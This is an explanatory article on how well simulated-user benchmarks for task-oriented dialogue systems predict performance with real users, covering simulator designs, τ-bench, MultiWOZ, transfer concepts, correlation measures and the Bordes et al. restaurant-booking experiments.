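# Simulated Benchmarks and Real Conversations: When Results for Dialogue Systems Carry Over

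## Simulated, role-played and real conversations as tests

A task-oriented dialogue system is a program that converses with a user to complete a specific task, such as booking a table, changing a flight or returning an order. Developers often test these systems on simulated conversations, with a second program playing the customer. Such tests are cheap and easy to score. But real customers mistype, change their minds and ask for things no designer planned for, so a system that does well with a simulated customer may do worse with real ones. Researchers have studied how far simulated scores predict real performance for systems ranging from the telephone systems of the 2000s to the language-model agents of 2026.

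*Learning End-to-End Goal-Oriented Dialog* (Bordes, Boureau and Weston, 2016) includes a sample restaurant-booking conversation in which a user asks for a table in Paris. The system needs four facts before it can search, so it asks for the other three, and the user answers Indian food, six people and a moderate price. The system then issues an API call, a formal request to a database or other software, containing the cuisine, city, party size and price range. The request goes to a knowledge base, a table that lists each restaurant's cuisine, location, price range, rating, address and phone number. The system offers the best-rated match first, then the next one if the user declines. Users may also revise the request along the way, as this one does by changing from Indian to French food, and the system must then issue a new call.

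### How a simulator makes a conversation

A user simulator is a program that plays the user's part in a conversation with the system under test. It first samples a goal, typically at random from the contents of the database. At each turn, it chooses the user's next act, such as stating a requirement or correcting a misunderstanding, and turns that act into a sentence. When the conversation ends, a scoring rule compares the outcome with the goal.

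Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?*, ran this cycle on tourist-information tasks with a fixed set of 1,000 goals. A goal might combine requirements (a Japanese restaurant in the centre of the city) with questions (its address and phone number). The system had 20 turns, each consisting of one user message and one reply. A conversation succeeded only if the venue the system offered met every requirement and the system answered every question.

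Fixed templates are the simplest way to supply the user's side. Bordes and colleagues' simulator has 43 sentence patterns for the user and 20 for the system, which it fills with names from the knowledge base. The user has up to four ways to say a given thing, while the system has only one. The rest is decided at random. For example, the simulated user has a one in four chance of accepting each restaurant it is offered, except the last on the list, which it always accepts. The conversations are so regular that a set of hand-written rules gets every response right.

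An agenda-based simulator has more freedom. *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, 2007) represents the user's state as a goal and an agenda. The goal consists of constraints and requests, and the agenda is a stack of the things the user still has to say, with the most urgent on top. In the paper's example, a user wants a bar that serves beer in the centre of town and needs its name, address and phone number. The agenda starts with three statements and three questions, with a goodbye at the bottom. When the system mistakenly proposes a wine bar and asks about price, the simulator pushes a correction and an answer about price onto the stack. The simulated user gives the correction at once and the answer in a later turn. Once the system names a bar and its street, the simulator removes the questions about name and address,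 leaving only the phone number question and the goodbye. The number of items the user says in each turn is random, but usually small.

This kind of simulator keeps to its goal, but someone has to write the rules, and *MUSE* (2026) describes that work as labour-intensive and hard to extend to new domains. Other researchers trained neural networks to imitate users in recorded conversations, but those simulators need enough recordings to learn from and are harder to interpret, as *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) points out.

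Most recent tests use a language model with a written goal to play the user. In the simplest version, included in the *UserSimCRS v2* toolkit (2025), the model is given a description of its task, an optional persona, the user's need and the conversation so far, and writes the user's next message. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) uses this method for customer service. In one task, the model plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can only do the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. She is also in debt, sad and very brief. The system under test is not given these instructions and has to find out what she wants through the conversation.

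A language model simulating the user has no stack to keep it on the goal, so it may omit part of the request or reveal a detail before the system asks for it. An omission can make the task impossible to complete, and an early disclosure can make it easier, so either fault can change the success rate even when the system stays the same. *ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines the two designs by having the language model update an explicit agenda stack through a few fixed operations before it writes the sentence.

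Estimates of how often these faults occur depend on what researchers count. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) report a simulator error rate of 40 percent on the τ-bench retail tasks, and a critical error rate of 12 percent. The rates fell to 16 and 6 percent on new telephone-support tasks, where the simulated customer operates a mock phone whose settings constrain what the customer can report. Yao and colleagues read 50 failed airline conversations for each of four simulator designs and blamed the simulated user for at most 4 percent of the failures. Many simulator errors evidently do not make the task fail, though a count based on failed conversations also misses any that succeeded because the customer gave too much away.

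### From templates to customer logs

People also supply test conversations, in settings that range from scripted exercises to ordinary work. The table lists the most artificial material first.

| Test material | Who chose the goal | Who wrote the user's words | Who knows the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template conversations | A random draw from the database | The researchers, as sentence patterns | The program that generated the conversation |
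| Language-model users | The test's designers, in a written instruction | A language model | The designers, who fixed the correct outcome beforehand |
| Role-played conversations | The researchers | A recruited person | The researchers, who hold the goal and the database |
| Live users with their own goals | The user | The user | Often only the user |
| Human-operated chat logs | The customer | The customer | The member of staff, whose reply stands as the answer |

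When a language model plays the user, designers can fix the correct outcome in advance without scripting the wording of the conversation. In τ-bench's 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, the system acts as a customer service agent with a database, tools for reading and changing it, and a written policy (for instance, basic economy tickets cannot be changed). Yao and colleagues wrote each customer's instructions so that only one final state of the database is correct. A program checks that the database ends in that state and that the system's messages contain the facts the customer asked for. In one task, the system must record a customer's return of a water bottle and include the amounts 54.04 and 41.64 in its replies. This check is fast and objective, but a system can pass it after breaking the policy, for example by filing the return without asking the customer to confirm.

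Later audits found faults in the tasks and the scoring, as *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) acknowledges. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, released corrected versions in March 2026 as part of *𝜏³-Bench*. GPT-4o, the best model in the original tests, completed 61 percent of the retail tasks and 35 percent of the airline tasks. By 2026, according to Sierra, leading models routinely scored above 80 percent.

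In a role-played conversation, real people pursue goals that someone else has assigned them. For *MultiWOZ*, Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues (2018) collected 10,438 written dialogues from 1,249 crowd workers, people who do small paid jobs online. One side played a tourist and the other a clerk with a search form. The tourist's instructions came from a random draw over categories such as hotels, trains and restaurants. A typical instruction was to ask for a moderately priced Australasian restaurant near the hotel, and for British food if there was none. The researchers deliberately made some first requests impossible so that the tourist would have to ask for something else.

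The set-up derives from the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which users believe they are talking to an automated assistant while a hidden person controls the replies (*Taskmaster-1*, 2019). *Taskmaster-1* also contains 7,708 "self-dialogs", in which a single worker wrote both sides. These also have human wording, but they involve no second person who could misunderstand it.

Other collections record people talking to actual machines. For the second Dialog State Tracking Challenge (DSTC2), a 2014 research competition, callers spoke by telephone to automated systems that searched for restaurants in Cambridge, England. The recordings contain speech-recognition errors and misinterpretations, and the systems did not always ask questions in the same order. The organisers recruited the callers and told them what to look for, whereas callers to Let's Go, a telephone service with live bus schedules, had their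 own reasons for ringing. According to Budzianowski and colleagues, a weakness of recordings of people talking to machines is that people adapt to the machine's limited understanding and begin to speak more simply than they otherwise would.

Human-operated logs avoid that, since the customer is writing to a person. One example is the set of restaurant-concierge chats that Bordes and colleagues used alongside their simulated bookings. Such logs are at the natural end of the table, but they have limits as evidence about a machine. A log records only the reply the employee gave, when several others might have worked as well. People may also write differently to a machine than to an employee, a concern that Schatzmann and colleagues raised about Wizard-of-Oz recordings.

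### Fixed transcripts, live interaction and three scores

Any of these conversations can be used as a fixed transcript. The system reads the conversation up to some point and selects the next response, and a program compares its choice with the recorded one. The transcript then continues as recorded, regardless of the system's choice. In a live interaction with a simulated or human user, the next message depends on what the system just said. A bad question may derail the conversation, or the user may get it back on track.

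Two scores apply to fixed transcripts. Per-response accuracy is the share of system turns for which the system chooses the correct response. Per-dialog accuracy is the share of conversations in which every choice is correct. Live interaction needs a success rate, which is the share of conversations in which the user's task is completed under the test's scoring rule.

Per-dialog accuracy falls quickly as conversations grow longer. If a system gets 96 percent of its responses right and its errors are independent, the chance of 18 correct responses in a row is 0.96^18, or about 0.48. To get nine conversations in ten entirely right, it would need to get about 99.4 percent of responses right. The full bookings in the experiment by Bordes and colleagues contain 18 system turns on average, and their best model scored 96.1 percent per response and 49.4 percent per dialog, almost exactly what would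 be expected if errors were independent.

Errors are often not independent. On a shorter exercise of about ten system turns, in which the system had to list restaurants in order of rating, the same type of model chose 75 percent of responses correctly. If its errors were independent, about 6 percent of conversations would have been perfect, but at most 2 percent were. Nearly every conversation required sorting by rating, which the model had not learned to do.

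A system can also succeed without matching a transcript perfectly. Asking questions in a different but harmless order counts as an error against the transcript, though a live user would still get the table. Transcript tests are lenient in another way, because the system never has to continue from its own mistakes. The two kinds of test can also rank components differently. Takanobu and colleagues compared TRADE and SUMBT, two programs that keep track of a user's requirements. TRADE recorded all the requirements correctly on 48.6 percent of turns and SUMBT on 46.7 percent. But in whole conversations with a simulated user, otherwise identical systems succeeded 27.8 percent of the time with SUMBT and 22.4 percent with TRADE.

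Customer service systems handle the same request many times, so Yao and colleagues also measured consistency with pass^k, the chance that a system completes the same task in all of k attempts. For a task with c successes in n attempts, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k of the c successes divided by the number of ways to choose k of the n attempts. The final score is the average over tasks. On retail tasks, GPT-4o scored 61 percent for single attempts but just under 25 percent for eight out of eight. If the tasks had been equally hard and the attempts independent, the second score would have been about 2 percent, so the model evidently succeeded nearly every time on some tasks and failed nearly every time on others.

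### Why developers simulate

The oldest reason for simulating users is a shortage of real conversations, which can't be recorded until a system works and has users. Schatzmann and colleagues put a typical recorded collection at around a thousand dialogues, when training a statistical system took around ten thousand. Their own training run used 60,000 simulated dialogues.

Simulated customers are also cheap. In the original τ-bench retail tests, the language model playing the customer cost 23 cents per task and the system under test cost 38 cents. A developer pays for the system under test whoever plays the customer, so only the simulated customer's share of the total can be avoided. Expensive models change the total more than they change that share. On *TAU-bench Airline*, a Princeton University leaderboard, one pass through the 50 airline tasks cost from 31 cents to 180 dollars for the 2025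 models.

Simulated users can give every competing system the same goals, which is difficult to arrange with people. Bordes and colleagues objected to crowdsourced tests because they prevent consistent comparison in exactly the same setting. This argument is weaker for users simulated by language models, whose wording varies from run to run, although pass^k uses that variation. Real conversations also raise privacy problems. Before using the concierge chats, Bordes and colleagues had to remove user identifiers, names, places, times and phone numbers, and the data remained proprietary. Conversations generated from templates contain no private details to remove, and anyone can download them.

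Researchers can also decide what a simulated test contains. Bordes and colleagues kept half of their cuisines and cities out of the training conversations to test whether a system could handle unfamiliar names. For telephone support, Barres and colleagues built 2,285 tasks by combining small faults, such as a phone left in airplane mode, and a program verified that each combination had a solution. The number of faults sets the difficulty. In Sierra's voice tests, designers can place a caller with an accent in a noisy coffee shop on a bad line and adjust how readily the caller interrupts. A simulator can produce a hundred times in an afternoon some combinations that a help desk might not see for months, but it can only produce those its designers thought of.

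## What it means for a result to carry over

Suppose a restaurant booking system completes 80 percent of its tasks with simulated customers. The developer might expect about 80 percent of real customers to get their tables. She might also conclude that the system is better than a rival that scored 70, that last week's change, which raised the score from 76, was worth making, or that the failed conversations show what to fix. Each conclusion needs a different kind of agreement between simulation and real use, and one can be right while the others are wrong.

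### Four senses of transfer

Level transfer means a system's scores in simulation and with real users are similar. Rank transfer means systems come out in the same order in both settings. Gain transfer means a change that improves the simulated score also improves performance with real users. Failure transfer means the simulated test exposes the same failures that real users encounter.

The invented figures below show that each can hold without the other three. They are success rates in percent for two booking systems, A and B, and the arrow marks a revision of A.

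| What holds | A, simulated | B, simulated | A, real users | B, real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level only | 70 → 72 | 71 | 72 → 70 | 71 |
| Rank only | 80 → 84 | 60 | 50 → 46 | 30 |
| Gain only | 80 → 84 | 60 | 40 → 44 | 50 |
| Failures only | 80 → 84 | 60 | 50 → 46 | 55 |

In the "level only" case, every simulated score is within two points of the real one, but the systems are so close that small errors reverse both their order and the effect of the revision. In the "rank only" case, A scores well above B in both settings, but simulation overstates both systems by at least 30 points and the revision makes things worse for real users. In the "gain only" case, the revision adds four points in both settings, but real users do better with B. If the simulated failures in all three cases come from booking codes that the simulator garbles, while the real failures come from customers who change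 their dates, a developer who reads the simulated failures will fix the wrong problem.

In the "failures only" case, simulated and real customers both misspell names and change dates. System A handles misspellings well and changed dates badly, and System B does the opposite. Simulated customers mostly misspell names, while real ones mostly change dates, so A scores higher in simulation but B scores higher with real customers. The revision makes A better with names but worse with dates, which raises its simulated score and lowers its real one. A developer who reads the failed simulated conversations will still find both faults.

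For a single revision, gain transfer is the same as rank transfer between the old version and the new one. Gain transfer needs its own name because developers choose revisions by their simulated scores, so they will tend to keep some that improve results with the simulator but not in real conversations.

These separations also occur in real data. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Level transfer failed, since every image-recognition model they tested scored lower on the new photographs, by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model on the old test fell from 82.9 to 72.2 percent, and AlexNet, a much older one, fell from 56.5 to 44.0. Rank and gain transfer held almost perfectly, since the order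 of the models hardly changed and each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one.

One simulator can also come closer to an agent's success rate with people while another comes closer to the kinds of errors the agent makes. In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) started from 483 conversations between people and a customer service agent, which succeeded in 61 percent of them. They then replaced the people with a language model, using several methods of giving it a persona. With GPT 5.4 Mini as the customer, a method called RealUserSim came within 5 points of the agent's success rate with people, and the researchers' own method, CUE, came within 10. But CUE came closer to the mix of agent errors seen with people. To match that mix, 18 percent of the agent's failures under CUE would have to move to a different category of error,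 compared with 27 percent under RealUserSim.

Level transfer also depends on how finely one divides the tasks. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found a success rate of 45.2 percent on retail tasks with people in the United States. The simulated rate on the same tasks works out to 50 percent, which is fairly close, but the calibration error was 15.1 points. This error is the average gap across groups of tasks sorted by difficulty. The failures differed too. The researchers blamed the agent for 48.9 percent of the failed simulated conversations they read, but for only 24.5 percent of the failed human ones.

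### The premises behind the inference

Designers of psychological and educational tests draw similar distinctions between kinds of validity, and *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies their terms to AI. Results have external validity if they generalise to other settings, and scores have predictive validity if they forecast later outcomes. A test has construct validity if it measures the concept it is meant to measure, such as helpfulness to customers.

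Level, rank and gain transfer are questions of external validity, because the setting changes from simulation to real use. They become questions of predictive validity when a developer uses the scores to forecast what will happen after release. Failure transfer is closer to a question of construct validity, because if a system loses points when the simulator garbles booking codes, its score partly measures tolerance of garbled codes.

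Salaudeen and colleagues point out that a test can predict an outcome well even when nobody is sure what it measures. A simulator with unrealistic customers may therefore still rank systems correctly. They also quote a 1955 paper by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." On this view, calling a user simulator valid or invalid makes little sense unless we name the conclusion we want to draw from it.

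Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, express the same idea as a formula, M(F) ∧ A → I. The measurements M of a set of models F support an inference I only when combined with assumptions A. They advise researchers to define the inference, state the conditions it needs, gather evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. For simulated conversations, the most ambitious inference is that a system which completes 80 percent of simulated tasks will complete about 80 percent of real ones. This inference needs five premises.

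| Premise | How it might be false | What it mainly supports |
|---|---|---|
| The goals are those that people have | Real customers also want to complain about last week's dinner | Level and failure transfer |
| The wording is like theirs | A customer types "tmrw nite, 6ish of us" | Level and failure transfer, and gain transfer for changes to language understanding |
| The needed facts are available in the same form | A customer asks if the terrace is heated, and the database has no such field | Level and failure transfer |
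| Simulated users act as people do | The simulator answers every question, while a customer gives up after the third | Level and failure transfer, and gain transfer for changes to how the system runs the conversation |
| The score records what users count as success | The booking exists, but the customer never learned the confirmation number | All four |

Level transfer needs all five premises, unless errors in opposite directions happen to cancel. A simulator can measure performance on each kind of task perfectly and still get the level wrong if it mixes the tasks in the wrong proportions. Suppose a system completes 90 percent of simple bookings and 40 percent of changed ones. If one in ten simulated customers changes a booking but half of real customers do, the success rate is 85 percent in simulation and 65 percent in real use.

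Failure transfer depends less on proportions. Each kind of difficulty has to occur often enough in simulation for someone to notice it, but it doesn't have to occur as often as in real life. Missing goals and missing facts are therefore a more serious problem than wrong proportions, because a system cannot fail on a request that no simulated customer makes.

The premise about success matters for how agents rank as well as for how high they score. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wanted a package for a YouTube channel, including a logo and a banner. In simulated repeats of the session, one agent drew both images and saved them as files, while another only wrote prompts for the user to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect", so a score that counts approval would rate the two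 agents equally on this request.

### Why a ranking can survive a false premise

Let s be a system's simulated success rate, h its success rate with people, and e the overstatement, s − h. For two systems A and B,

h(A) − h(B) = [s(A) − s(B)] − [e(A) − e(B)].

If a false premise inflates two systems' scores by the same amount, the difference between the scores is still correct. Suppose system A scores 80 and system B scores 65 with simulated customers who never make typing errors, and real typing errors cut each score by 20 points. The real scores are then 60 and 45, so the simulation overstates both but gets A's 15-point lead right. A constant overstatement is also easy to correct with a small sample of human conversations.

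A simulator can overstate two systems' scores by different amounts and still rank them correctly, as long as the difference is smaller than the simulated lead. Suppose A scores 80 in simulation and B scores 65. If typing errors in real conversations lower A's score by 30 points and B's by 20, A still wins by 50 to 45. If they lower A's score by 40, B wins. With any given simulator, a large lead is therefore more likely to hold than a small one.

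Recht and colleagues' image models all seem to have lost nearly the same amount of accuracy on the new test. The researchers attribute the drop to slightly harder photographs, and they could recover the original accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest ones. Dialogue systems are less likely to show such a uniform gap between simulated and real results. If one system matches keywords and another uses a language model, misspellings will probably hurt the keyword system more. If a team has tuned its system against the simulator for months, that system's simulated score may also be inflated in a way its competitors' scores are not.

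Unequal error can be hard to see in the conversations. Zhou and colleagues told a simulated user to favour one agent by excusing its errors and giving it warmer feedback. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but none of the measures of simulator quality they applied from three earlier studies reliably detected the favouritism.

### Correlation and rank correlation

Researchers usually summarise the agreement between simulated and human scores with a correlation. Pearson's correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the points on a graph of one score against the other follow a straight line:

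r = Σ(s − s̄)(h − h̄) / √[Σ(s − s̄)² × Σ(h − h̄)²],

where s̄ and h̄ are the averages. Subtracting 30 points from every human score, or halving them all, leaves r unchanged. A perfect correlation is therefore no evidence of level transfer.

Kendall's tau uses only the order of the systems. It is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. A variant called tau-b adjusts the divisor for ties. Zhou and colleagues used tau to compare six simulators' rankings of nine agents with a ranking based on real users' reactions. The best simulator reached 0.67. Nine agents make 36 pairs, so without ties a tau of 0.67 means 30 pairs in the right order and six in the wrong one.

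The simulator that ranked systems best was not the most realistic. The one whose users behaved most like the real population had a tau of only 0.44, or about ten pairs in the wrong order. In tests of search engines, *SimEval-IR* (2026) reports that measures of a simulator's realism correlate with the accuracy of its rankings at no more than 0.43 in absolute value when two data sets are pooled, though the correlation reaches 0.75 in one of them. One form of realism, having simulated users respond to quality, does seem essential for ranking. Simulators that took a search result's relevance into account had taus of at least 0.77 against a ranking based on relevance judgements, while a simple one that used only the result's position did no better than chance on three of the four collections.

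Both kinds of correlation can mislead. Pearson's is very sensitive to a single system that is much better or worse than the rest. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) found this in machine translation, where researchers use automatic measures of quality in place of human ratings. Across 22 English-to-German systems, one such measure correlated with human ratings at 0.92. Without two outlying systems, the correlation fell to −0.01. Correlations across small groups of systems were also very unstable. For German to English, the measure BLEU correlated perfectly with human ratings on the systems ranked second to fifth, but at −1 on the top four.

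Rank correlation has a different weakness, because swapping two nearly equal systems lowers it as much as swapping two very different ones. *AutoSim* (2026) compared simulated rankings of conversational search systems with relevance judgements from the US standards institute NIST. Among the six systems closest in quality, tau was 0.33 on the 2023 collection and 0.87 on the 2024 one. Six systems form 15 pairs, so five pairs were reversed on the 2023 collection and one on the 2024 collection. Mathur and colleagues recommend looking at pairs of systems directly. They count separately how often a measure shows an improvement that people do not see and how often it fails to show one that they do.

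What a correlation shows also depends on what each data point represents. *SimulatorArena* (2025) reports correlations between simulated and human ratings across single conversations, across groups of similar tasks, and across whole systems. A correlation across conversations can arise because the same tasks go badly in both settings, so only the correlation across systems is evidence about rank transfer.

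### Five systems from 2020

In an early comparison, Takanobu and colleagues published enough figures for readers to check most of this by hand. The systems are long obsolete, but the comparison still clearly shows how the senses of transfer differ. The researchers ran 16 systems on 1,000 simulated tourist-information tasks, then chose five of them and hired 100 crowd workers to talk to each. The workers pursued goals from the same set and judged for themselves whether the task had succeeded.

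The five systems differ in their components. BERT, a neural language model, and SUMBT both help interpret what the user wants. A system then either follows hand-written rules and replies with stored sentences, or uses LaRL, a neural network that chooses and words the reply in one step. DAMD does all of this with a single network.

| System | Components | Simulated success (%) | Human success (%) | Gap (points) |
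|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT, rules | 80.9 | 62 | 18.9 |
| 16 | DAMD | 48.5 | 23 | 25.5 |
| 11 | BERT, LaRL | 47.7 | 23 | 24.7 |
| 13 | SUMBT, LaRL | 40.4 | 14 | 26.4 |
| 6 | SUMBT, rules | 27.8 | 27 | 0.8 |

Level transfer clearly failed for four of the five, and the researchers say that simulation "remarkably overestimates" performance. Goals and missing facts cannot explain the gap, since people and simulator used the same set of goals and the same database. The researchers attribute the gap to wording, because the simulator's sentences came from MultiWOZ, the same collection of conversations used to train the systems, and so rarely contained anything unfamiliar to them. But the definition of success also changed. In simulation, a program checked a formal record of what each side had said, whereas the workers gave their own opinion. We can't tell from the figures how much of the gap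 is due to each cause.

The paper does not give the correlation across the five systems, which is the relevant measure of rank transfer. A new calculation from the published success rates gives a Pearson correlation of 1,234.7 / √(1,542.9 × 1,386.8), or about 0.84, but the rankings agree less closely. Of the ten pairs of systems, six are in the right order, three are in the wrong order and one is tied in the human scores, so Kendall's tau-b is (6 − 3) / √(10 × 9), or about 0.32.

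System 1 accounts for most of the difference between the two coefficients. It is far ahead in both settings, and Pearson's correlation across the other four systems is about −0.30. Mathur and colleagues flag a system as an outlier if its distance from the median human score, divided by a robust measure of spread, is above 2.5, and System 1's ratio is 6.6.

The simulator ranked more than the winner correctly, though. All three reversals involve System 6, and the other four systems are in the correct order. Those four have similar gaps, between 19 and 26 points, and without System 6, Pearson's correlation is above 0.99. With so few systems, however, the conclusion depends almost entirely on which one is left out.

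Takanobu and colleagues report a separate correlation for each system, ranging from 0.46 to 0.72, and conclude that simulated and human evaluation agree moderately well. A correlation within one system, presumably across its tasks, can indicate whether the same tasks go well in both settings, but not how the systems rank against each other. System 6 has the highest correlation, 0.72, although it is the system that makes the simulated and human rankings differ.

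Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. With 100 conversations, a human success rate of 23 percent has a 95 percent margin of error of about 8 points, and a rate of 62 percent has a margin of nearly 10. System 1's lead of 35 points over the next system is far too large to be chance, but System 6's lead of 4 points over Systems 11 and 16 could easily be. If five fewer workers had reported success with System 6, tau-b would have been 0.74 instead of 0.32.

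The workers' other ratings also suggest that System 6 was better with people than its simulated score indicates. They rated each system from one to five for language understanding and for the appropriateness of its replies, and System 6 came second on both. One possible reason for the gap, which the paper does not test, is that the simulator got stuck. In a sample conversation, System 6 missed the price range, and the simulated user then kept asking for a postcode until the task failed. A person might have rephrased the request or restated the price.

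### Is simulation good enough for early development?

Takanobu and colleagues conclude that simulated evaluation is still a valid alternative to human evaluation, "especially in the early stage of development". Their best evidence is System 1, which led by 32 points in simulation and by 35 with people. A team looking for one clearly superior design would therefore have chosen correctly without paying human evaluators.

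Much of early development, however, consists of replacing one component and seeing whether the score rises. Four of the five systems allow such comparisons because they combine two ways of interpreting the user with two ways of replying. Replacing the rules with LaRL in the BERT system lowered success by 33 points in simulation and 39 with people. The same replacement in the SUMBT system raised simulated success from 27.8 to 40.4 percent but lowered success with people from 27 to 14 percent. Chance alone would produce a human difference that large about one time in fifty, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the pair is one of ten in the table. Still, the best estimate is that a developer who trusted the simulator would have adopted a change that roughly halved the number of satisfied users.

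The other two changes, which replaced BERT with SUMBT, lowered success in both settings. Three of the four component changes therefore affected success in the same direction in simulation as with people, and the two that lowered it by more than 30 points in simulation also did so with people. These figures support using the simulator to detect very large differences, but give little support for using it to choose between designs 10 or 15 points apart.

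Using simulation to decide which systems people test also risks excluding good ones. System 6 came tenth of the 16 systems in simulation but second with crowd workers. They tested it only because the researchers picked the best performers from different types of system, rather than the five with the highest simulated scores. Nobody knows how the other eleven would have done with people.

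## The restaurant-booking experiment and the concierge chats

Bordes and colleagues compared simulated scores with scores on real customers' conversations in a 2016 preprint, four years before Takanobu and colleagues hired their crowd workers. The paper was published in 2017 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They tried the same methods on simulated restaurant bookings, on telephone calls to automated systems, and on text chats between customers and the human operators of a concierge service. The methods that learn from or search through past conversations ranked in the same order on all three. The researchers concluded that simulated conversations can serve as "an effective evaluation proxy".

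### Five tasks from one simulator

Bordes and colleagues used their template simulator to make four tasks that each isolate one part of a booking, and a fifth that combines them.

In Task 1, the user's first message gives none, some or all of the four facts the system needs (cuisine, city, party size and price range). The system must ask for any missing facts in a fixed order and then issue the correct API call. In Task 2, the user then changes the request one to four times, and the system must check that the user has finished before it issues an updated call. In Task 3, the system has search results for at least three matching restaurants and must offer them in order of rating until the user accepts one. In Task 4, the user has already chosen a restaurant and wants its phone number, its address or both. Task 5 combines the first four tasks into one full booking.

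Each task has 1,000 conversations for training, 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for testing. No request appears in both training and testing. Another 1,000 test conversations use the cuisines and cities held out of training, which have a separate knowledge base of 600 restaurants.

At each turn, a model picks its reply from 4,212 candidates instead of writing one. The candidates include every system sentence and API call in the simulated conversations.

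### Telephone calls and concierge chats

Task 6 uses the DSTC2 telephone calls, in which recruited callers asked automated systems for restaurants. *The Second Dialog State Tracking Challenge* (Henderson, Thomson and Williams, 2014) reports that the instructions sometimes required callers to ask for more than one restaurant, and that callers changed at least one requirement in 44.5 percent of the test calls. Bordes and colleagues converted the call transcripts into text conversations and added API calls and their results. They also gave the restaurants ratings so that a model could predict which one the system would offer. This produced 1,618 conversations for training and 1,117 for testing, with about eight system turns each.

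The callers in Task 6 were real people, but the correct answers are replies from machines that often misrecognised the callers' words. On the test calls, the speech recogniser had a word error rate of 28.7 percent. A model receives what the caller actually said, without the recognition errors that led to some of the machines' odd replies, so it can lose points for failing to predict those replies.

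The test calls also went to a system that took none of the training calls. Henderson and colleagues did this on purpose, because their competition tested programs that track what callers want, and such programs should work with more than one system. In Task 6, however, a model has to predict one system's replies after training on the replies of others. Williams, Asadi and Zweig (2017) also noticed, in *Hybrid Code Networks*, that the recorded system sometimes announces that no restaurant matches without first consulting the database, so the conversation contains no search result from which a model could infer this.

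The concierge chats are closer to ordinary use, because the customers had their own reasons for writing and a person answered them. Bordes and colleagues collected about 4,000 chats and kept 402 for testing, each with about four operator messages. Customers wanted more than table bookings and drifted from their original requests, and both customers and operators made typing errors. Facts about restaurants did not come in a structured table, a difficulty that later researchers studied separately. Operators could answer without looking anything up, so a chat did not necessarily include the API call that occurs in every simulated booking.

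### How the methods choose a reply

The simplest method, word matching, picks the candidate reply that shares the most words with the conversation, giving extra weight to rare words. A nearest-neighbour method finds the most similar user message in the training conversations and reuses the reply that followed it.

Supervised embeddings are lists of numbers that a model learns to assign to words. The model scores a candidate y against the conversation x as

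f(x, y) = (Ax)ᵀBy,

where x and y are word counts and A and B are matrices. Training adjusts the matrices until the true next reply scores higher than randomly chosen wrong ones.

A Memory Network also uses embeddings, but it stores the earlier messages separately and can give more weight to the ones that matter for the next reply. It works in five steps.

1. The network turns each earlier message cᵢ into a vector, mᵢ = AΦ(cᵢ). Φ counts the words in the message and adds markers for who wrote it and when, and A is a learned matrix.
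2. It turns the user's latest message into a vector q in the same way.
3. It compares q with every stored message and converts the results into weights that add up to one, pᵢ = softmax(qᵀmᵢ). Stored messages that resemble q get large weights.
4. It adds up the stored messages in proportion to their weights, multiplies the sum by a learned matrix R and adds the result to q, so that q₂ = q + R Σ pᵢmᵢ. It can then repeat steps 3 and 4 with q₂ in place of q. Each pass is called a hop.
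5. After the last hop, it scores every candidate y by multiplying the final q by WΦ(y), where W is another learned matrix, and picks the highest.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for Indian food in Paris and then switches to French food. Over three hops, the weight on the message about French food rises from 0.19 to 0.31 to 0.68, and the network issues the correct new call. In an example from Task 3, the network offers the right restaurant first, but it puts almost no weight on that restaurant's rating and, in the last hop, 0.75 on its party size. The researchers attribute the correct answer to luck.

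Embeddings represent exact values poorly. Two phone numbers have similar embeddings, and a name that never occurred in training has no useful embedding. Bordes and colleagues therefore tried adding entity-type features, which are special words for each of the seven types of fact in the knowledge base, such as cuisine, phone number and address. If a candidate reply contains a phone number that also appears earlier in the conversation, the program adds the special word for phone numbers to that candidate. The network can then learn to answer a question about a phone number with a candidate that has this special word, whatever the digits are.

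### The scores

The researchers had to loosen the scoring for the chats. In a sample conversation, a restaurant is full for brunch and the customer asks for the earliest availability. The operator's recorded reply is "i'll check". The Memory Network ranked this reply fourth, after "i'm on it", "i'll find out" and "i'll take a look", which would have been equally good answers. The researchers therefore count a response as correct if the recorded reply is among the model's ten highest-ranked candidates.

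The table gives per-response accuracy in percent, with per-dialog accuracy in parentheses.

| Method | Task 5 | Task 5, unfamiliar names | Task 6 | Concierge chats (top ten) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 100 (100) | 100 (100) | 33.3 (0) | not tested |
| Word matching | 4.6 (0) | 4.6 (0) | 1.6 (0) | 1.1 (0.2) |
| Nearest neighbour | 57.1 (0) | 48.4 (0) | 21.9 (0) | 13.4 (0.5) |
| Supervised embeddings | 75.4 (0) | 58.2 (0) | 22.6 (0) | 14.6 (0.5) |
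| Memory Networks | 96.1 (49.4) | 65.5 (0) | 41.1 (0) | 16.7 (1.2) |

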